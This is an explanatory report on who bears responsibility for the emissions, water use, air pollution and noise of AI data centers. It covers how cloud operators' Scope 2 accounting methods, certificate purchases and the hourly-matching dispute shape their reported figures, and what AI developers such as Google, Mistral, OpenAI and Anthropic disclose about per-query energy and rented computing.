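# Corporate responsibility for the environmental and health costs of AI data centers

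## What environmental costs do AI data centers create, and who is responsible for them?

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The computers use a lot of electricity, and many of their cooling systems evaporate water. The power plants that supply them often burn gas or coal, and some data centers burn gas or diesel on site. The exhaust warms the climate and makes people ill. Neighbors may also have to live with noise and heavy new demand on the local water supply.

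Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people who are not party to the activity that causes it and is not included in the activity's price. A chatbot subscriber pays for the electricity the chatbot uses, but not for the asthma attack of a child who lives downwind of the power plant. The question of corporate responsibility is whether a company ought to prevent that attack or pay for it. This is hard to answer because several companies usually stand between the subscriber and the power plant.

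### From a request to its effects

AI requests run on servers, computers that hold several chips built for the heavy arithmetic of AI. According to *Energy demand from AI* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, servers account for around 60% of the electricity used in a modern data center, and storage and networking equipment for about 5% each. Cooling takes from 7% in the most efficient large sites to over 30% in older company server rooms.

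The energy an AI request uses depends on the task. A simple text answer now typically uses less electricity than a television does over the same time, according to the IEA's April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Video generation, long reasoning and agent work can use hundreds or thousands of times more than a simple text answer. Energy use per task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but total consumption keeps rising because people use AI more often and for more energy-intensive tasks.

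AI has also increased the amount of power that new data centers need. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026) point out in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* that most older data centers draw one or two megawatts or less, while new requests for a grid connection generally exceed 100 megawatts and can approach 1,000. When a load that large joins the grid, some power plant has to produce more. In the United States, that is frequently a gas plant and less often a coal plant. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid therefore argue for judging a new data center by its marginal emissions, meaning the extra pollution from the plants that respond to it, rather than by the grid's average emissions.

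Nitrogen oxide emissions depend heavily on the fuel. The emission factors work out at roughly 0.3 kilograms per megawatt-hour for gas, 4.4 for coal and 15 for diesel. These figures assume no exhaust controls, and the gas figure comes from small boilers rather than turbines, so they are more useful for ranking the fuels than for estimating any actual plant's emissions. Diesel's high emissions matter because nearly every data center keeps diesel generators on site for power cuts. The generators seldom run, but operators have to test them.

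Connecting a data center to the grid takes years, so some developers plan to generate power on site with gas turbines and engines. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, puts planned US projects of this kind at 47 gigawatts. Much of that may never be built, since satellite tracking by the IEA found land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the projects. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. SpaceXAI, the AI developer formerly called xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026, already runs one site on such power, using turbines in Southaven, Mississippi.

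Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. Some cooling systems remove this heat by evaporating water. Others use air or a closed loop of liquid, which saves water on site but can take more electricity. Generating electricity also uses water, so a data center that evaporates none itself may still consume a good deal of water in another county. De Vries-Gao (2025), in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, cites an IEA estimate of 560 billion liters of water for the world's data centers in 2023. Two-thirds of that went to generating the electricity, a quarter to cooling on site, and about 8% to making the hardware.

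Data center fans, chillers and cooling towers run day and night, and people nearby describe a constant hum. The Network for Public Health Law's *The Public Health Costs of Data Centers and What Policy Can Do* (2026) puts the noise at 90 decibels or more, a level that can damage hearing. But the neighborhood measurements that Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid collected range from 40 to 59 decibels. Outdoor noise starts to annoy people and interfere with their activities at 55 decibels. These measurements are few and come from single sites, but they suggest that for most neighbors, sleep loss is a more plausible complaint than hearing damage.

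Making the chips also has an environmental footprint, from mining, chemicals and factories that use a lot of power. De Vries-Gao notes that these "embodied emissions" make up 23% of total emissions for information technology as a whole, but a smaller share for data centers, because the machines there use so much electricity once they are running.

### Carbon dioxide, soot and smog

Different gases and particles from a power plant can harm different people. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a ton emitted in Mississippi warms the planet as much as a ton emitted in Malaysia. Warming hurts some countries more than others, but the power plant's location does not affect who is harmed by it.

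PM2.5 consists of airborne particles up to 2.5 micrometers across, small enough to pass deep into the lungs and from there into the blood. Researchers link it to more deaths than any other air pollutant, mainly through heart and lung disease. Nitrogen oxides, or NOx, form when fuel burns at high temperatures. They irritate the lungs and react in the air to form more PM2.5 and, in sunlight, ozone. Ground-level ozone is the main ingredient of smog and inflames the airways. These pollutants last from hours to a few weeks, so people living downwind breathe the most of them.

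The harm a data center does to people's health depends largely on its location. Of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States, Kauf counts 19 within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people. This proximity matters mainly for sites that run their own turbines, because their exhaust can reach a large population. When a site draws on a distant power plant, the exhaust is released there instead.

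Companies usually report emissions in three categories, called scopes, which hide this difference. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own equipment, such as diesel generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys, which companies can calculate using the local grid's average mix or their clean-power contracts. Scope 3 covers emissions from suppliers and customers, including the factories that made the chips. When an AI developer rents computing from a cloud company, the emissions from the electricity normally fall under the cloud company's Scope 2 and the developer's Scope 3.

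Scopes 1, 2 and 3 cover only greenhouse gases, so a company can report all three in full without disclosing the PM2.5 and NOx from the same chimneys.

### How much electricity, and how much of it is AI

The most detailed American estimate comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research center in California. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that the country's data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (192 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of all US electricity. Their central estimate for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8% of the national total, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3%. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, counted operating and planned sites and reached a similar range of 9 to 17% by 2030 in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026).

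The IEA estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, which would be around 3% of global demand.

No one reads these totals off a meter. Smith and colleagues start from market researchers' counts of servers and chips shipped, estimate the average power each machine draws, and then multiply by the overhead for cooling and other equipment. The average draw is the weak point. They calculate it as

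average power = (power when working × share of time working) + (power when idle × share of time idle)

The laboratory assumes that in 2030, servers that answer users' requests will work 20% of the time and draw 20% of their maximum power when idle. Idle hours would then add 16% of maximum power to the average and working hours at most 20%, so more than two-fifths of the electricity would go to servers waiting for requests. Industry experts told the laboratory that idle power might be as high as half the maximum, because operators keep servers partly active so they can respond faster, but a chip company's hardware architect confirmed the 20% figure. Raising both assumptions to 30% increases the 2030 total from 649 to 782 terawatt-hours, the largest change from any single scenario in the study.

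For lack of better data, the central case assumes that all the world's custom AI chips, such as Google's, are in the United States. This probably raises the estimate, since some of them run in Asia and Europe. A 2025 IEA forecast that used a broadly similar method came to only about 430 terawatt-hours for the country in 2030. Data center electricity use is clearly growing, but these two careful forecasts differ by half, which is too much to support precise claims about 2030.

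AI's part of all this is less certain still. The estimates for recent years look like this:

| Source | What it measures | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, cited by de Vries-Gao | World data center electricity, 2024 | 15% |
| Other research cited by de Vries-Gao | World data center power, end of 2024 | 20% |
| Gartner | AI servers in world data center electricity, 2025 | 21% |
| Gartner | The same, 2026 | 31% |
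| Smith and colleagues | AI servers in US data center electricity, 2030 | 55% |

The estimates differ partly because AI's demand grew and partly because they define it differently. The consultancy Gartner (2026) counts only AI servers and lists cooling separately. Including a proportional share of the cooling would raise AI's share of the 2025 total from a fifth to about a third. De Vries-Gao suggests that AI might have reached almost half of data center demand by the end of 2025, but that compares a year-end figure for AI with the 2024 average for all data centers. Measured against the IEA's 2025 total, AI's share is closer to two-fifths.

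AI's share of the environmental damage from data centers is hard to estimate because the underlying records are missing. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) cites two reasons from the IEA, that AI tasks are getting harder to distinguish from ordinary computing and that there is little data on the energy each kind of work uses. De Vries-Gao examined the disclosures of eleven technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and found that none reported any figures specific to AI. The resulting estimate of AI's carbon dioxide emissions in 2025 ranges from 32.6 to 79.7 million tons, so any attempt to charge AI companies for their share of the damage would start from a number that may be off by a factor of two.

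### The chain of companies

The programmer's request may involve half a dozen organizations. An AI developer trained the model and decided how large it should be and how much computing each answer may use. The developer may own its servers or rent capacity from a cloud operator. The operator chooses the site, the cooling system and the power contract, unless it leases the building from a landlord, who may have installed the backup generators. An equipment company may own any turbines on site and lease them out. An electric utility supplies the rest of the electricity and plans which power plants to build or keep open.

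State and local agencies issue most of the permits for air pollution and construction. According to the Network for Public Health Law, the federal Environmental Protection Agency is not pursuing nationwide rules specific to data centers, so states and localities have wide discretion.

Some companies fill several of these roles at once. Google develops models, runs a cloud and builds data centers, so there is little doubt about whom to hold responsible. When a developer rents from an operator that leases turbines, each company can blame the next.

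People who try to assign responsibility along this chain usually appeal to one of three ideas. The most familiar is the "polluter pays" principle, which holds that whoever causes the harm should answer for it. This is easy to apply to an on-site turbine, because the company running it can be identified, but harder to apply to grid power. The utility burned the gas, but it would not have done so without the data center's demand, and the data center would not have drawn the power without the developer's orders. All three helped cause the harm, and the principle alone does not determine how to divide the costs among them.

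Another idea is that those who profit from a data center should pay for the harm it causes. This would make the developer and the cloud operator responsible even when someone else owns the source of the pollution. It has an obvious fairness, since people downwind breathe the exhaust whether or not they use the product. But many others benefit too. Landlords collect rent, counties collect taxes, and users get a service for less than its full cost. A company that earns a lot from a data center may also have no control over how the local utility generates its power.

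Lawyers and economists often prefer to ask who could prevent the harm most cheaply, and the answer depends on the harm. For NOx from turbines, it is whoever specifies the equipment, because selective catalytic reduction, which removes most NOx by reacting it with ammonia over a catalyst, is easier to include at the start than to add later. For exposure to fumes and noise, it is whoever picks the site. For wasted idle power, it is the operator, who controls the servers' power settings, perhaps together with a developer willing to accept slightly slower answers. For the grid's fuel mix, it may be the utility and its regulators, though a large cloud company also has some influence as a buyer. This test seems the most useful of the three for deciding who should act, because it links each harm to a decision that somebody can change. It is less useful for deciding who should compensate people already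 harmed, which depends more on who caused the harm and who profited from it.

Many in business would say that a company that obeys its permits and pays its bills has met its duty. They would argue that legislatures and agencies exist to weigh jobs and services against pollution and, unlike companies, answer to voters. A firm that spends more than the law requires may also lose business to one that does not. It is also not obvious why a data center should owe more for a kilowatt-hour than an aluminum smelter does, since the IEA expects data centers to account for only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions worldwide in 2035.

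Complying with permits and paying bills is enough where the rules already make companies pay for the damage they cause, but the rules don't do this for most of a data center's emissions. A data center's own air permit covers only the equipment on its site, usually the backup generators. Most of its emissions come from generating the electricity it buys, and those fall under the power plant's permit, which limits pollution but doesn't make anyone pay for the illness caused by the pollution it allows. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid conclude that existing regulation and power markets may not fully account for harms that depend on place and time, as the harms from PM2.5 and NOx do. A company can therefore comply with all its permits and pay all its bills while people downwind still bear the cost of that illness.

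## How do cloud operators report energy use and emissions, and what do the figures show?

Large cloud operators publish annual sustainability reports with tables of their energy use and greenhouse gas emissions. The reports follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards from the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Under the Protocol, companies calculate Scope 2 emissions, those from the electricity they buy, in two ways, and the results can differ widely. For the same electricity in 2024, Meta's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* (2025) gives 5,967,348 tons by one method and 1,358 tons by the other.

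### Two ways to count Scope 2 emissions

The location-based method multiplies a company's electricity use by the average emissions rate of the grids it draws on. The market-based method takes account of the power and certificates the company has bought. A wind or solar farm earns a certificate for each megawatt-hour it produces, which the owner can sell with the power or separately. A company that buys a certificate and retires it, so that nobody else can use it, may count one megawatt-hour of its own use as emission-free.

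Take a data center that uses 1,000,000 megawatt-hours a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour:

| Method | Calculation | Reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 1,000,000 × 0.4 | 400,000 tons |
| Market-based, with certificates for 90% of the year's use | 100,000 × 0.4 | 40,000 tons |
| Hourly, with clean power for 60% of use in the same hour | 400,000 × 0.4 | 160,000 tons |

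The power plants run the same way in all three cases, and the last two rows can describe the same contracts. The data center runs day and night, but solar farms produce most of their power around midday, when the company may have bought more than it can use. If purchases and use are totaled over a year, the midday surplus offsets electricity used at midnight. Matching them hour by hour excludes 300,000 megawatt-hours of surplus, and reported emissions quadruple.

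Location-based accounting gives a company almost no credit for paying for a new wind farm, because one farm barely changes the grid average. Market-based accounting gives credit, but just as much for a certificate from an old wind farm that would have run anyway. It can also count clean power twice, because a company without certificates normally uses the grid average, which still includes wind power that others have claimed. Europe has published emission factors for the "residual mix", which exclude the claimed power. Elsewhere no comprehensive factors exist, as Google's parent company, Alphabet, acknowledges in the appendix to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*.

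Both methods also rely on averages, so neither measures the marginal emissions that Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid recommend using.

### How Google's emissions fell and hit a record

*Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026), by Google's chief sustainability officer, reports that the company's electricity demand grew 37% in 2025 while its operational emissions fell 2%. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's total emissions rose 18% in the same year, to a record. Both emissions figures are correct because operational emissions include only Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2, which came to 2.9 million tons. Supply-chain emissions, which come largely from making servers and building data centers, are several times larger and grew 25%.

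Google's clean-power contracts took 12.3 million tons off its reported operational emissions. Its Scope 2 emissions were 15.1 million tons by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based method, which counts those contracts. By the location-based method, operational emissions probably rose by about a third, roughly in line with electricity use, unless the grids became much cleaner within a year.

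The 2% decline may also depend on how Google classified some of its emissions. Google rents space in data centers that other companies own, and for 2025 it counted the emissions from those buildings' cooling and other overhead electricity under Scope 3. These emissions came to 555,000 tons, equal to 19% of operational emissions. If Google's 2024 figure still counted that electricity under Scope 2, moving it to Scope 3 would more than explain the decline.

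Google tracks its climate goals with a smaller, "ambition-based" total, which leaves out some Scope 3 activities that the company places outside its goals and subtracts some purchases that the Protocol does not yet recognize as reducing emissions. Brandt estimates that Google products helped others cut emissions by 41 million tons, "roughly three times" Google's own emissions, which implies an ambition-based total of about 14 million tons. The three scopes in the reviewed data add up to 18.8 million tons with market-based Scope 2, or 31.2 million with location-based Scope 2.

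The 18% rise seems to refer to the ambition-based total. Operational emissions made up about a quarter of that total in 2024 and supply-chain emissions about three-quarters, so a 2% fall in operational emissions and a 25% rise in supply-chain emissions give an overall rise of 18%. Ernst & Young reviewed the three scopes but not the ambition-based total. Its review gave only limited assurance. The accountants asked questions and analyzed the data, which is much less work than a full examination, and found nothing that needed a material correction.

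Google matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable energy for the ninth year running but still reported 2.8 million tons of emissions from electricity. The 100% figure is a worldwide annual total, so a surplus in one country can make up for a shortage in another, and it includes the renewable power already in local grids. For Scope 2, a company has to match its use within each market. Google's shortage is in Asia-Pacific, where contracts cut its location-based emissions by only 16%, compared with 93% in North America. The region accounts for 15% of Google's location-based Scope 2 emissions and two-thirds of its market-based Scope 2 emissions.

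The supply-chain figure behind the record is the least certain of these numbers. Google used data from its suppliers and other partners for only about 7% of its emissions from capital goods, which include servers and buildings. It estimated the rest from models of the carbon emitted in making each component, or from the amount of money it spent. Microsoft puts its share at 78%, though the two companies may define supplier data differently.

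### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

The other three companies also reported higher emissions in 2026. The table's figures come from Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), Amazon's 2025 sustainability report, and *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026), which describes Meta's report. Microsoft's figures cover the year to June 2025, and the others cover calendar 2025 unless marked otherwise.

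| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 44.0 million MWh, including fuel and heat; electricity up 37% | 37.0 million MWh, up 24% | 100% matched with renewables over the year | Up 35%; 100% matched over the year |
| Scope 2 by location, million tons | 15.1 | 12.0 | Not used in the headline total | About 8.2 |
| Scope 2 by market, million tons | 2.8 | 2.7 | About 4 | 0.001 (2024) |
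| Scope 3, million tons | 15.9 | 18.2 | About 61 | About 11.8 |
| Rise in headline total | 18% | 25% | 16% | 45% |
| Detail by location | Emissions by world region | Electricity and water at 29 locations | Energy efficiency by cloud region | Map of data centers and clean-power projects |
| Outside assurance | Limited | Limited, except site data | Statements in appendix | Limited (2024 data) |
| Main climate target | Net zero by 2030, kept | Carbon negative by 2030, kept | Net zero by 2040, kept | Net zero in 2030, under review |

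The Amazon figures were calculated by applying the percentages in its report to a total of 80.85 million tons. The figures for Meta's 2025 emissions were calculated by applying the growth rates reported by Clancy to the company's 2024 Scope 2 figure and to the 2021 Scope 3 figure in Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025).

Microsoft's market-based Scope 2 emissions rose more than tenfold, from 0.26 to 2.71 million tons, mainly because of an accounting change. In February 2025 the company stopped buying "spot" certificates, which it had bought on short contracts and separately from any power, and removed them from its accounts. Location-based emissions, which better reflect what happened at the power plants, rose 21%. The certificates had done little for the climate, but giving them up made Microsoft's reported increase in emissions larger. Its total under the Protocol rose 27%, compared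 with about 12% if it had bought enough certificates to keep its market-based figure flat.

Microsoft says it prefers to spend on long-term contracts with clean-power projects, which take time to deliver. About half of its contracted carbon-free capacity is still in the planning stages, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Microsoft reported reaching 100% "direct renewable electricity" in the same year. Its contracts and on-site generation covered 93% of its use, and the measure also counts the renewable share of ordinary grid power.

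Microsoft's site data is the most useful part of its report for people who live near a data center. It lists electricity use for 29 places where the company owns data centers, from 3.1 million megawatt-hours in Boydton, Virginia, to 6,362 in Querétaro, Mexico. Together they used 15.9 million megawatt-hours, or 43% of the company's total. The list leaves out data centers that Microsoft leases, and Deloitte, which reviewed the company-wide data, did not review the list.

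Amazon's total is by far the largest of the four, but it also covers warehouses, deliveries and the manufacture of Amazon-branded products. Emissions from purchased electricity, counted after clean-power purchases, make up about 5% of the total and grew 34% in 2025. In *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says* (McDonnell, 2026), Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, says the data center buildout will keep pushing emissions up for years.

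In November 2026 Amazon set a new target to cut its emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030 (Hurst, 2026, *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030*). At 35% of the 2019 rate, its total emissions from electricity would fall only if it used less than about 2.9 times as much electricity as in 2019. Google's electricity use in 2025 was roughly 3.5 times its 2019 level. If Amazon's use grew by the same factor by 2030, it could meet its target and still emit 22% more from electricity than in 2019.

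*Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge* (Clancy, 2026) reports that Amazon has not published the 2019 starting figure for its carbon-intensity target, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the cut the company has already made. Thomas Day of the NewClimate Institute, a climate research group, told Clancy that the target continues a pattern of weak pledges because it does not require lower total emissions. Chris Roe, who directs Amazon's carbon work, defended the target as a clear signal of how far the company has cleaned up the power it uses. A target of this kind can show whether Amazon is buying cleaner electricity, but not whether it is doing less damage to the climate.

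Meta reported the fastest growth in emissions. Its emissions from capital goods rose 58%, and its Scope 3 emissions are now more than double their 2021 level, which the company had promised not to exceed. Meta's executives say they planned for steady growth and falling clean-energy costs, but AI drove faster growth than they had planned for, while waits for permits and grid connections delayed new clean power. They are reconsidering the 2030 deadline for net zero. *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) reports that Meta has contracted more than 30 gigawatts of clean energy, but less than half of it is running.

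In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is pursuing seven new gas-fired units, with more than 5,200 megawatts of capacity, to serve Meta's data centers. Under the current rules, Meta could keep reporting almost no market-based emissions from this electricity if it holds enough certificates. Its location-based figure would include some of the gas plants' emissions, but only as part of the regional average.

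Harder contrasts Meta's 45% increase with the smaller ones at Google, Amazon and Microsoft. That ranking is less reliable than it looks because Google's percentage leaves out part of Scope 3, Amazon's includes its retail business, and Microsoft's reflects credits for low-carbon fuel certificates and renewable power for customers' devices. Meta's total with location-based Scope 2 emissions rose 39%, from 15.6 to 21.7 million tons. Growth in electricity use is easier to compare, and Meta's 35% is close to Google's 37%.

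Google, Microsoft and Amazon say they are keeping their long-term targets, although their emissions are moving further from those targets. Microsoft's emissions are more than 50% above those of 2020, the base year for its promise to be carbon negative by 2030. Brandt calls Google's goals "intentionally aspirational" and says they are getting harder to reach. Meta has acknowledged that its target date may be unrealistic. It also has two supporting targets, a 42% cut in Scope 1 and 2 emissions and the Scope 3 limit. Clancy gives 2030 as the deadline for both, but Meta now lists the end of 2031.

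### The dispute over hourly matching

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is revising its Scope 2 standard. The proposal would keep market-based accounting, but a certificate would count only if the clean power was produced in the same hour the company used electricity, and on a grid that could deliver it to the company's site. In the worked example above, the data center would have to report 160,000 tons instead of 40,000. A company could not apply solar contracts in Texas to a data center in Virginia, or to electricity used at night.

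Google has prepared for such a rule more than most companies. In 2025 it began using "granular certificates", which record the hour and place of generation, as Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* reports. Google's Stauffer (2026) argues in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* that the certificates support a cleaner and more reliable grid. Certificates for scarce hours should be worth more, which would give companies a reason to pay for batteries, geothermal plants and nuclear power instead of more midday solar. Other businesses are interested too. In June 2026 the nonprofit Climate Group launched a coalition to promote round-the-clock carbon-free electricity, according to BusinessGreen's *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition* (2026).

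On the other side, Amazon and Meta have backed the Emissions First Partnership, a business group that wants companies to count the emissions their purchases avoid, wherever the clean power is produced. Suppose a company could pay for a solar farm on a distant coal-heavy grid, where each megawatt-hour avoids 0.9 tons of carbon dioxide, or on its own gas-heavy grid, where it avoids 0.4. The distant farm would avoid more than twice as much carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, but under the proposal it would not reduce the company's Scope 2 figure. Opponents also worry about the cost of hourly matching, the lack of hourly data in many countries and contracts already signed under the old rules.

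These objections are reasonable, but they don't justify the present rules, which don't give the distant farm extra credit for replacing coal either. Avoided emissions are also harder to check, because someone has to estimate what would have happened without the purchase. And the argument works only for carbon dioxide, which does the same damage wherever it is emitted. A solar farm that replaces coal in another state does nothing for people who breathe the exhaust of a gas plant built for a local data center. Clean power on the same grid at the same hour is worth more to them, although it doesn't guarantee that the nearest plant runs less.

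The companies also have an interest in the outcome. Google already has a system for hourly matching, while a company that relies on annual certificates would have to report higher emissions for the same electricity if hourly matching were required. Day accuses Amazon of using its influence to push for looser accounting rules. *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight* (Worland, 2026) describes the wider debate as one over who is responsible for each ton of carbon, and says its outcome could reshape climate policy.

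The proposal is not yet in force. In July 2026 the Protocol published a summary of responses to its public consultation. It planned a second consultation later that year and expected to publish the new standard in 2027, according to Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026).

Some companies may have to disclose hourly figures sooner. Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets and assesses companies' targets against them, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour. Companies would not have to buy clean power for the night, but one that claims 100% renewable electricity might have to publish a much lower hourly figure beside that claim.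 Holder (2026), in *Could new SBTi standards force corporates to overhaul their clean power claims?*, expects that the guidance could change how companies talk about their climate work.

### NOx and PM2.5

Even perfect hourly accounting would leave out NOx and PM2.5, because the three scopes cover only greenhouse gases. Google's reviewed tables break emissions down into carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and hydrofluorocarbons, which are refrigerants. Nitrous oxide is a greenhouse gas and is different from NOx.

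Microsoft's 2026 fact sheet covers the same four gases plus sulfur hexafluoride, and has no table for NOx or PM2.5. It no longer includes the "Other emissions" table that appeared in the previous edition, the *2025 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2025).

The energy tables give some indication of local pollution, because diesel generators emit a lot of NOx. Microsoft's use of diesel and crude oil rose by half in a year, to 253,236 megawatt-hours. But Microsoft reports this figure only for the whole company, so people living beside one of its data centers cannot find out how much it burned there.

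## What do AI developers disclose about their models and rented computing?

The large cloud operators publish company-wide totals, but as of August 2026, neither OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, nor Anthropic, which makes Claude, had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions, set a net-zero target or published a sustainability report, according to Raimonde and Maxwell's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026). Anthropic had joined Frontier, a coalition that pays for carbon removal. OpenAI pointed to its promise to build data centers in ways that benefit local communities, including by using less water.

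SpaceX and Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026. A US company must first file an S-1, which describes its business and risks. SpaceX revised its S-1 to name water scarcity as a risk, but according to Raimonde and Maxwell it did not address emissions. In its filing, Anthropic outlined a plan to move from leased space toward dedicated data centers. Worland (2026), in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO*, reports that the company is relying on gas for this expansion and has said little about the climate.

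Unlike most companies, Anthropic has a legal duty, as a public benefit corporation, to weigh its stockholders' financial interests against "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct" (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Those people seem to include residents living beside the turbines that power its models. But Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which assesses the company's progress toward its charter, is organized around five goals, none of them environmental.

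### Energy and emissions per query

Some developers have published figures for a single request. The most detailed come from Google's study of its Gemini chatbot, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), which covers the median text prompt in May 2025. The active AI chips alone used 0.10 watt-hours. Including the servers' ordinary processors and memory, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, and cooling and other overhead brought the total to 0.24 watt-hours. The emissions figure also includes a share of making the hardware, but the study leaves out training, the user's device and the internet connection.

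Mistral, a French developer, published a life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model in July 2025. It covers greenhouse gases, water and the use of scarce materials, and includes the manufacture of servers as well as their operation. OpenAI has published much less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave figures for an average ChatGPT query in a June 2025 blog post but did not explain how the company had calculated them.

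| | Google | Mistral | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Median Gemini text prompt | 400-token answer, about a page of text | "Average" ChatGPT query |
| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | No figure | 0.34 Wh |
| Greenhouse gases | 0.03 g | 1.14 g | No figure |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL | 0.32 mL |
| Includes training | No | No | Not stated |

Mistral's emissions figure is 38 times Google's, but the two aren't directly comparable. A page of text is probably a longer answer than the median Gemini prompt produces. Google also used market-based accounting, which gives it credit for its clean-power contracts. On a grid that emits 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour, the Gemini prompt's 0.24 watt-hours would cause about 0.1 grams of emissions from electricity alone, three times Google's total figure. The water figures are even less comparable, because Google counted only water consumed at its data centers, while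 a life-cycle assessment also includes the water used to generate electricity and make the equipment.

Mistral also reported totals of 20,400 tons of emissions and 281,000 cubic meters of water for training its model and 18 months of use. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) called the report the best data available on a major lab's energy use, but regretted that it did not separate training from use.

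Even with that split, there would be no obvious way to assign training emissions to a query. Suppose training a model emits 10,000 tons. That adds 10 grams to each answer if the model gives a billion answers, but only 0.1 grams if it gives 100 billion. Nobody knows which figure is right until the company retires the model. Maura Hodge, who leads sustainability work at the accounting firm KPMG in the United States, told Raimonde and Maxwell that there is no standard way to measure these emissions yet.

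In a December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, disclosed that training its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours. At the chips' maximum power of 700 watts, that comes to about 2,000 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. A 100-megawatt data center could use that much in less than a day. DeepSeek's figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments, so it doesn't show how much electricity the company used to develop the model.

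### From one query to a year's electricity

Google's emissions per median Gemini prompt fell 44-fold in the year to May 2025. Electricity per prompt fell 33-fold, and emissions from that electricity fell 47-fold. Emissions fell further than electricity use because the market-based emissions rate also fell, not because the models became more efficient. Google's total electricity demand still rose 37% in 2025, although most of that electricity may be unrelated to Gemini prompts.

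A median is also a poor basis for estimating a total. Take an imaginary chatbot that handles 10 billion requests a day at 0.24 watt-hours each. It would draw 100 megawatts around the clock, about as much as one new data center. Now suppose that one request in a hundred is a long agent task that uses 1,000 times as much electricity, which is within the range the IEA gave in April 2026 for the most demanding kinds of work. The average becomes

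(99 × 0.24 + 1 × 240) ÷ 100 = 2.64 watt-hours

The chatbot now needs about 1,100 megawatts, although the median request still uses 0.24 watt-hours. A developer could therefore publish an accurate median while most of its electricity went to tasks the median doesn't reflect. Total electricity use, or the average per request along with the number of requests, would be much more useful for estimating the environmental impact.

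### Anthropic's computing at Colossus

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. The agreement covers about 325,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a reduced fee for the first two months. The total is nearly $45 billion, and either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports. Colossus 2 runs on the Southaven turbines, just across the state line.

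The carbon dioxide from those turbines belongs in SpaceX's Scope 1, because a SpaceX subsidiary owns the site and SpaceXAI runs the equipment. SpaceX couldn't use renewable energy certificates to reduce this figure, since the certificates apply only to purchased electricity. For Anthropic, the same emissions would normally fall under Scope 3, because they come from a service it buys. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is designed to allow this overlap, which gives both the supplier and the customer a reason to cut the same emissions. But if SpaceX doesn't publish its emissions, Anthropic has to get the figures privately or estimate its share.

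Some of these emissions could arguably belong in Anthropic's Scope 2, depending on who operates the data centers. Under the Protocol, a company that controls a leased facility can count the facility's purchased electricity as its own, and Anthropic rents all of the capacity at Colossus 1. However, SpaceX calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements" in its filing, as quoted by Willison (2026), which suggests that SpaceX operates the data centers and Anthropic is a customer. If so, Scope 3 is the better fit.

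Neither company had published an emissions figure for Colossus by August 2026. California required large companies to submit their first Scope 1 and 2 reports by November 10, according to Linklaters' *California SB 253 CARB defers first year reporting deadline to November 10*. But the state does not expect to require Scope 3 reports until 2027, so Anthropic could leave out most of its rented computing for another year. A company that was not collecting emissions data in December 2024 could also send a letter instead of figures, as Farella Braun + Martel's *CARB Provides Updated Guidance on California Climate-Reporting Laws* explains. Anthropic told Raimonde and Maxwell that it was working with Watershed, a carbon accounting company, to measure its footprint and comply with the law.

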